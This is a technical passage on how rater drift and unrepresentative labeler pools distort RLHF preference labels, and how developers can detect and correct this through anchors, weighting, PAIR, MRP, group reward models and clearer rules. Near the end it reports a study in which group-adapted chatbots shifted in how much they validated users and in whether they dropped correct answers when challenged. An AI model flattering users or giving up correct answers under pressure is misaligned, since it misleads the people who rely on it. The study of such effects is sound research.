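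A rater's accuracy can change within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowdworkers each labeled 200 images in sequence, along with 10 attention checks. One worker passed eight of the checks and was almost perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half before partly recovering. This case shows that passing most attention checks doesn't guarantee steady work, but it doesn't show how common drift is, because the researchers picked this worker as an example of it.

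### How much exam scorers drift

Research on exams gives the best evidence of how large rater drift is, and much of it is reassuring. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) covers a test used in several US states from 2016 to 2018. The researchers measured drift using answers that experts had already scored. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while essay scoring became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved students' results by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

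The total is small partly because changes in opposite directions offset each other and a student's result combines many answers. An individual judgment can change more. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* describes a clinical exam for medical students. Examiners scored the same filmed performances 6.2% lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early, so the students can't have caused the difference.

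Some evidence of stability is weaker than it looks. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed practitioners who rated children's difficulties at home, at school and elsewhere. A year after training, their ratings still correlated with the correct ones at an average of 0.89 to 0.99, depending on the subject. But a correlation doesn't change if everyone adds a point to every rating. The similar three-year results also cover only 193 of the original 315 people.

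Raters differ in how much they drift. Summarizing earlier research, Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reports that some stay stable while others change gradually. Uto's model estimates how severe each rater is in each period, on the assumption that severity usually stays close to its previous value:

severity in this period = severity in the last period + a random change

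The model estimates the typical size of the random change separately for each rater, so a large value identifies a rater whose standard is changing. Using data from neighboring periods makes the estimates more accurate than treating each period on its own. Other models also allow raters to differ in consistency, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes the common ones for assuming that severity and consistency don't depend on the order in which people rate things.

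Judging by the Chatbot Arena votes, shifting standards affect ratings of a single answer more than choices between two, so these sizes apply better to harm ratings than to preference labels. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers for scores from 1 to 10, but the scores tended to drift during training as labelers adjusted to the model's changing outputs, so the researchers switched to asking for the best of four answers. Comparisons don't protect against a change in who the raters are, though.

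### False alarms and misses

**Leaked anchors.** Anchors work only if raters treat them like any other task. In OpenAI's 2019 project, Scale mixed benchmark questions into the contractors' work. The benchmark outputs came from the starting model, so they became distinguishable from the other outputs as training changed the model. A contractor who spotted them could have labeled those carefully and rushed the rest. Raters may also discuss anchors with each other, which would make the pool look steadier than it is. To check for leaks, the developer can hold back a reserve of similar comparisons and have raters label a few each round. A new gap between results on the familiar and reserve anchors suggests a leak. When anchors need replacing, raters should label the old and new ones in the same round so that results from before and after the switch can be compared.

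**Changed instructions.** Small changes to a task can look like a change in the raters. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which the share of "offensive" labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of the same labeling task. It also recommends randomizing the order of items, because order can affect labels. NCES has no cross-year reliability figures for the 2008 arts test, because scoring procedures had changed, or for the 2011 writing test, because it had moved to computers. A developer that redesigns its labeling screen should likewise start a new baseline, or run the old and new screens side by side for one round.

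**Seasonal swings.** A pool may change every year and then change back. If group A consists mainly of students and its share of labels rises from 50% to 65% each summer, the preference for X will rise from 55% to 59.5% and fall again in the autumn. The developer should therefore compare July with the previous July. It should also collect anchors at the same hours, since the mix of countries on a marketplace can change within a day. With less than two years of data, the developer can't tell a seasonal swing from the start of a lasting change.

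**Unrecorded traits.** The decomposition counts a change in composition as a change in judgment if the developer hasn't recorded the relevant trait. Suppose groups A and B differ in politics, but the developer records only gender, and each group is half women. When the pool moves from 50/50 to 80/20, the share of women stays the same, and both women and men appear to have shifted toward X by 9 points. The developer could find the mistake by checking returning raters, whose choices wouldn't have changed.

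An average can also stay flat while the labels change. If the pool becomes more cautious about medical questions and less cautious about political ones, a single chart may show nothing. Separate charts for each topic solve this, but each chart needs enough labels of its own, and false alarms become more frequent. With three-sigma limits, ten independent charts produce a false alarm about once in 37 rounds, compared with once in 370 for a single chart.

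### Whether any developer monitors this way

No AI developer is publicly known to follow the whole procedure. Companies may do so privately, but none has published a series of anchor results from a pool that supplies its training labels.

The closest published account of monitoring a rater pool for change comes from Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI in 2019. Scale used benchmark questions to remove contractors who did badly, and the researchers sent 5% of their questions to five labelers each to measure agreement. Neither check was designed to track how the pool changed over time. Even with both, the researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run had finished. They planned to collect later labels in batches so they could check each batch before training on it.

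General advice is easier to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "annotator drift" among common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Eckman and colleagues recommend monitoring agreement in real time. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the standard checks, such as questions with known answers and measures of agreement, have problems with preference data. Anchors avoid one of those problems because the developer only needs to know how people answered before, not which answer is right.

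Regular checks are practical on a large scale. In NAEP, a second person scores 5% of the answers in large samples and 25% in smaller ones, and senior staff review the agreement reports every day, according to NCES. A round of 400 anchor labels would have added less than 0.2% to the largest weekly batch that Meta collected for Llama 2.

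## Correcting for an unrepresentative or changed pool

Suppose a developer wants its labels to represent a public that is half group A and half group B, but 80% of the labels come from group A. The developer can recruit differently for the next batch, weight the labels it already has, model the groups separately, or write rules that leave less to each rater's judgment. Recruiting should come first if there is time, because the later steps can't supply opinions that were never collected.

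### Recruiting different raters

A quota sets how many labels each group will supply. If the last 1,000 labels included 800 from group A and 200 from group B, a new batch with 200 from A and 800 from B would bring each group's total to 1,000. The quota has to count labels rather than people, and it needs a cap on each person's output, because a few prolific raters could otherwise fill B's quota.

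Using several vendors offers the same protection as using a second marketplace. If one vendor closes or replaces its workforce, the developer can compare the new raters with the remaining ones. This requires extra contracts and training, and differences in pay and working conditions between vendors could affect the labels. Two vendors may also employ some of the same people.

The law can prevent a developer from hiring raters by demographic group, which is the most direct approach, as it did for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues did not explain the legal reasons. US law bans racial discrimination in contracts as well as in employment, so calling raters contractors doesn't solve the problem. A developer can still advertise more widely, add vendors in other countries and require languages or training that the task needs. It should take legal advice before setting hiring quotas for race, sex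 or religion.

With a marketplace's sampling tools, the developer describes the sample it wants, and the platform offers the task only to people whose profiles fit, until each quota is full. This differs from hiring because the developer doesn't review named applicants and reject some of them. But these tools suit short research studies, and months of paid labeling look much more like a job, so a developer may not be allowed to use a filter even if the platform offers it.

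Filters also find people with a trait more reliably than they exclude them. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) used Prolific's screening questions to recruit 52 people with direct experience of immigration, religion or gender and sexuality issues, and 52 people without it. When the researchers later asked about this experience, all 52 people in the first group reported having it, but so did seven in the comparison group. Five of those seven were among the 12 people in the religion comparison group, for which the screening question was narrower than the later one.

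To find harms that outsiders would miss, the developer may need to recruit more raters from a group than its share of the population. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used separate pools of African American and LGBTQ raters to judge online comments for insults, threats and attacks on identity. If the developer also wants an overall figure for the population, it has to give these raters' labels less weight.

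### Weighting existing labels

A post-stratification weight compares a group's share of the target population with its share of the labels:

weight = share of target population / share of labels

Group A's weight is 50/80, or 0.625, and group B's is 50/20, or 2.5. During training, the developer multiplies each label's contribution to the loss by its weight. The pooled preference for X returns from 64% to 55%:

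(0.8 × 0.625 × 70%) + (0.2 × 2.5 × 40%) = 55%

This takes no new labels, but it costs precision. Half the result now depends on B's 200 labels, so chance variation among them matters more. If judgments vary about equally within the two groups, the weighted dataset is worth:

effective labels = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640

The loss grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided.

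| Labels from A and B | Weight for A | Weight for B | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 960 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.63 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |

In the 80/20 pool, weighting is worth the added noise on a contested question. With 1,000 independent labels, it removes a 9-point error and raises the standard error only from about 1.6 to 2.0 points. But if the groups differ by less than about 4 points, the imbalance causes an error of less than 1.2 points, and the added noise outweighs the benefit. With 100,000 labels, weighting helps once the groups differ by more than about 0.4 points, so developers with large datasets should usually weight.

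Weighting can increase the influence of a few prolific raters. In the earlier pool of 100 people, two members of B supplied 8% of all the labels but carry 20% of the total weight after weighting. The effective number of raters doesn't reveal this increase. It falls only from 31 to 30, because the weights also reduce the influence of A's prolific members. The developer should therefore check the largest individual shares after weighting and cap them if necessary.

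Weights can also add error if the developer gets either share wrong. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI. Weighting the sample to match all adults would have made it look more like people who don't use AI, so the researchers estimated the age and education of AI users and matched those instead. The share in the pool can be wrong too, because a survey overstates any group that is more willing to answer, as Difallah and colleagues found with Indian workers. If a developer recorded a group's share of the pool as 16% when it was 12%, the group's weight would be a quarter too low.

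### Copying labels from underrepresented raters

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler way to apply weights, called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). The developer calculates the weights, multiplies them all by the same constant and rounds them to whole numbers, then copies each label until it appears that many times. In the running example, multiplying by 1.6 turns the weights into 1 and 4, so each label from B would appear four times. The dataset would grow from 1,000 labels to 1,600 but would still be only as informative as 640 equally weighted labels.

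The researchers tested PAIR on simulated labels for 3,000 tweets. They started with 12 real people's judgments of whether each tweet was offensive, then modeled a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator. Type A was less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same margin, which the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points.

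| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, same number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each appearing twice |

They trained a small text classifier on each set, with five random seeds. To measure calibration, they compared the classifier's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of people who had called it offensive. The classifiers trained on unbalanced data became less well calibrated as the two types moved further apart. The PAIR classifier stayed close to the one trained on representative data.

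The F1 score, a common measure of yes-or-no accuracy, hardly differed between the training sets. If 70% of people find a tweet offensive, a classifier that predicts 60% is 10 points off but still correctly labels the tweet as offensive. Similarly, a developer that checks only which answer a reward model scores higher could miss an error in how much higher it scores. Later training can magnify such an error, as earlier sections showed.

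For hate speech, the results were unclear. Over much of the range, the other classifiers, including those trained on unbalanced data, were better calibrated than the one trained on representative data. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the design of their simulation combined with the rarity of hate speech, which accounted for only about 17% of the labels. If no real annotator called a tweet hateful and the margin is 20 points, type B's rate rises to 20%, but type A's can't fall below zero, so the supposedly representative pool averages 10% instead of 0%. That probably made the representative data a poor standard. On tweets that had divided the original annotators, where this problem doesn't arise, PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech as well.

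The simulation shows that copying works when group membership is the only cause of the difference and the developer knows everyone's group. It can't measure how often real pools meet those conditions. It also used only one version of each dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

### Weights compared with a balanced panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested weighting on real preference labels. They used the international PRISM dataset, with US adults as the target population. A lottery drew a panel of 145 raters who approximately matched US figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained one model only on this panel's labels and another on everyone's labels, with each rater weighted by their chance of being in the panel. They also made each rater's influence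 independent of how many labels the rater had supplied.

They then asked each model 3,000 questions drawn from the principles that Americans had chosen in the Collective Constitutional AI project, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they followed those principles.

| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Share of rankings won against the model trained on all labels equally |
|---|---|---|---|
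| All labels, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |
| Panel only | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |

The weighted model's advantage is small but larger than the published margin of error. That margin covers variation between test questions but not between training runs. Some of the gain may also come from evening out the influence of prolific raters rather than from matching the US population.

The panel's larger advantage is harder to explain. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over many lottery draws, training on panels has the same objective as training with their weights. Better group shares therefore can't explain the gap. It could come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training on a tenth of the data for the same number of steps, which showed the model each pair about 20 times instead of twice. Shortening the panel's training didn't change the ranking of the models. But the main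 comparison doesn't include a model trained on 145 raters picked at random, which would help distinguish the explanations.

The researchers conclude that it is better to collect preferences from a representative group than to correct for an unrepresentative one later. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they chose the panel from people who had already given labels. The panel had roughly American proportions of each religion and age group, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and many were British or from other countries.

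### Where weighting fails

Weights can't correct for a group that supplied no labels, because the formula would divide by zero. A developer could instead have a language model imitate the missing people. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* and found that the imitations agreed only moderately well with real people's ratings. For a group with no raters, the developer would have no real ratings to check the imitations against.

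Weighting can make the estimate worse if the raters from a group are unusual members of it. Suppose half of the target population belongs to B and prefers X 40% of the time, but the few members of B in the pool prefer it 80% of the time. The unweighted estimate is 72% and the weighted one is 75%, while the correct figure is 55%. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) calls post-stratification "no silver bullet" because it assumes that the people sampled from each group represent the rest of that group.

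Matching many traits at once produces too many small groups. The largest dataset that Xu and colleagues used has 17,172 raters with 2,535 combinations of traits, an average of about seven people per combination. A chatbot-safety dataset has 123 raters with 48 combinations, an average of fewer than three. One way to avoid this is raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population's gender split, then its age split, and repeats until both fit. But it can produce the right share of women and the right share of people over 60 while leaving too few women over 60.

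Finally, demographic weights can't correct for a difference that the recorded demographics don't capture. In the earlier case where A and B differ in politics but not in gender, weighting by gender would leave the preference at 64%. Sap and colleagues found that toxicity ratings also vary with raters' beliefs, so a pool could match the census on every trait and still judge differently from the public. To weight by beliefs, the developer needs a good survey in which the target population answered the same questions.

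Another approach avoids group labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights individual training examples to fit a reward model to a chosen target dataset. A developer could collect a modest number of labels from the intended population and use them to weight a much larger collection whose raters it knows little about. The result would still depend on how well the smaller set represented that population.

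### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Pollsters partly address the problem of small groups using multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP). It began as a way to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023) notes that it has also performed well with an extremely large but unrepresentative sample of volunteers.

The method has two stages, as *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow* (2022) explains. First, the researcher fits a regression that predicts the answer from people's traits. Each combination of traits, called a cell, gets an estimate that mixes its own data with what the regression predicts from similar people. In the simplest version:

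cell estimate = (n × cell's own rate + k × predicted rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of independent labels from the cell, and k is the variance of a single label within a cell divided by the variance of cells' true rates around the prediction. If the label variance is 0.24 and the true rates typically differ from the prediction by 10 percentage points, k is 0.24 / 0.1², or 24.

Suppose five of the six labels from one cell favor X, a rate of 83%, but the regression predicts 50%. If the prediction counts as much as 24 labels, the estimate is (5 + 12) / (6 + 24), or about 57%. With 600 labels and the same 83%, the estimate would be about 82%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a cell's own labels when the cell is large, and more on labels from similar people when it is small.

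In the second stage, the researcher averages the cell estimates in proportion to the population. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) gives the formula, where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of people in each cell and N is the whole population:

population estimate = (N₁/N × estimate for cell 1) + (N₂/N × estimate for cell 2) + …

The same calculation over a subset of cells gives an estimate for a smaller group, such as women over 60.

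A developer could adapt this to preference labels, but the regression would also need the rater and item terms described earlier. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* explains that a multilevel regression of this kind handles unbalanced groups and combinations of traits. The developer would add the population averages and train the reward model on the resulting preference for each comparison.

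MRP can produce an estimate even for an empty cell, but it predicts that estimate from other people's answers. If older women disagree with both older men and younger women for a reason the regression omits, the estimate will be wrong. MRP also can't detect that a cell's members are unusual or that the important difference lies in beliefs nobody recorded. It uses sparse data better than ordinary weights do, but the developer should still recruit more people from any cell that could change the result.

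### Modeling the groups separately

Weighting produces one combined preference, so a developer that changes its target has to calculate new weights and train again. Jury learning keeps the raters' views separate until the end. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as using a model to predict how a group of annotators with specified demographics would judge a piece of content. A developer could specify a jury with six members from A and six from B, average their predicted choices and get 55%. If the target changed, the developer could specify a different jury without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

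Xu and colleagues developed a more elaborate predictor, DEM-MoE, which sends each judgment through parts of a neural network chosen according to the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. They compared it with jury learning and other methods on five datasets. On the largest, which contains toxicity ratings, DEM-MoE predicted ratings best for every demographic group, while jury learning did much worse. On chatbot safety, where demographics had little influence, a fine-tuned Llama model did better than DEM-MoE and the other methods.

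These scores are weaker evidence about a changing pool than they seem, because in four of the datasets, 85–92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data. A method could do well by learning individual raters' habits, and it might do much worse with new raters. Demographic records may not be essential. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that adding demographic information improved predictions somewhat, but that models could predict people's ratings effectively without being given that information directly.

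Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group. In the running example, A's model would learn a gap of 0.85 in favor of X and B's would learn a gap of −0.41, regardless of each group's share of the labels. The developer could then combine the two models in the proportions it wanted. However, B's model would have only 200 of every 1,000 labels, and a separate model for each rater would have even less data.

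Halpern and colleagues describe a solution where raters share a few common reward components and each person has a different mixture of them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by using the personalized rewards as potential jury members and letting the jury change over time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions that together reflect how people's preferences divide, without sorting raters into groups beforehand. That could help when the real division doesn't follow demographic lines, but the set would still reflect whoever is in the pool, so if 80% of the labels come from A, A's views will dominate it.

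A developer could also give each group its own chatbot. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the side effects by adapting four models to each of 13 American demographic groups. They rewrote Pew survey questions as chatbot conversations and trained the models to prefer each group's most common answer. Direct preference optimization matched the groups best of the three methods they used.

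That method improved every group's match, but not equally, even though each group had the same amount of training data. Democrats started ahead and gained more, so their lead over Republicans roughly doubled. Models adapted to women gained about three times as much as those adapted to men.

The training also changed how the models treated users in situations unrelated to the survey questions. The researchers showed the models posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models adapted to Republicans validated these people less than before in all four cases, and those adapted to Democrats validated them more in three of the four. But the models adapted to Democrats were also less likely to accept the posters' account of the conflict, and less likely to abandon a correct factual answer when a user challenged it.

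Averaging these measures hid much of the change, because increases and decreases canceled out. For 9 of the 52 models trained with direct preference optimization, the average barely moved even though at least one measure had shifted by more than a standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once and used survey answers, not raters' preference labels. Some of the changes may also reflect opinions about families or relationships rather than flattery. The result is still a good reason to test a group-specific model on more than how closely it matches the group.

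### Replacing discretion with written rules

If the target is a written policy, the developer may need clearer instructions more than a balanced pool. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to one of three sets of instructions and had them all label the same 200 tweets. The table shows how often two annotators agreed and their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

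| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no measurable benefit, so raters need explanations and examples of how to apply a standard, not just an instruction to follow it.

The experiment measured disagreement between individuals rather than between demographic groups, but rules that make everyone answer alike must also shrink the differences between groups. Suppose rules settle 80% of comparisons and all raters follow them, while groups A and B still differ by 30 points on the rest. Their average difference across all comparisons falls to 6 points. Moving from an even pool to an 80/20 split would change the labels by 1.8 points instead of 9.

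Under a fixed policy, the people who write the rules make this choice, and their mistakes affect every label. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people don't help write them. They recommend a diverse pool even for raters who apply a fixed policy, because no rulebook covers every case.

Examples in the instructions can also unintentionally influence raters. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that crowdworkers had written and found that the workers often imitated patterns in the examples. Models could then learn the instruction writers' habits instead of the task. These workers wrote text rather than choosing between answers, so the finding applies most directly to raters who write prompts, model answers or rubrics.

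Principles can also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favored. In Anthropic's harmlessness data and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On those pairs, somebody has to decide which principle matters more. A policy that ranks its principles, or specifies when one overrides another, leaves less of that decision to raters.

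Even when at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, human raters chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. This shows that we can't learn what standard raters used by adding a list of principles to an existing dataset. It isn't evidence that raters disobeyed instructions, since nobody had given them this list, and some of the disagreement may come from GPT-4o applying principles badly.

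AI judges also have discretion in applying the rules. On Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3 went against the agreed principles in 15.6% of the cases where it expressed a preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%. GPT-4o did so in under 1%, but it had also interpreted the principles. Changing the judge can therefore change the labels even when the rules stay the same.

Detailed rules are the wrong remedy when the labels are supposed to measure public opinion. If the developer tells raters what counts as offensive, they will mostly agree with each other, but their labels won't show what the public finds offensive.

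### Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

The right remedy depends on what the developer found when it looked for the cause.

| Diagnosis | First remedy | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| A group has no raters, too few, or only unusual ones | Recruit from it through other channels | Time, money and legal limits |
| The recorded groups have the wrong shares, but each has enough typical raters | Weight the labels | Less precision |
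| Many combinations of traits matter and most have few raters | MRP | Wrong predictions for thin or empty cells |
| The groups disagree strongly and the target may change | Separate group predictions or reward models | Less data per group and possible side effects |
| Raters interpret a written policy differently | Clarify the rules and relabel | The authors' choices affect every label |
| The important difference is in a trait nobody recorded | Record it, then recruit or weight | Privacy, and the need for population figures |
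| Returning raters changed after new instructions or working conditions | Fix that cause and relabel | Some labels may be unusable |
| Only the models' outputs changed | Leave the rater pool alone | None, if the diagnosis is right |

Developers can combine these remedies. A sensible plan for the 80/20 pool is to weight the current batch and set a quota for the next one.

Testing whether the weights worked requires labels that weren't used in the correction. The developer could recruit a new sample of raters from the target population, through a different channel if possible, and have them label the anchor set. If the weights worked, the weighted labels on the same comparisons should match the new ones. Checking that the weighted pool is half A and half B doesn't show that the correction worked, because the weights guarantee that split.

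The test needs enough labels to detect a remaining error. With 400 independent labels from the new sample and 1,000 weighted ones from the old pool, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. The developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting the original 9-point error if it remained, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a remaining error of 4 points. The developer should report topics separately and compare the sizes of the preferences, not only which answer wins.

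The last step is a training experiment like the one described earlier. The developer trains one model with the correction and one without, and people from the target population judge the two. The developer should also test behavior the correction was not meant to change, such as factual accuracy and flattery. If the corrected labels match the target but the two models are indistinguishable, the correction has fixed the dataset without changing what users see.
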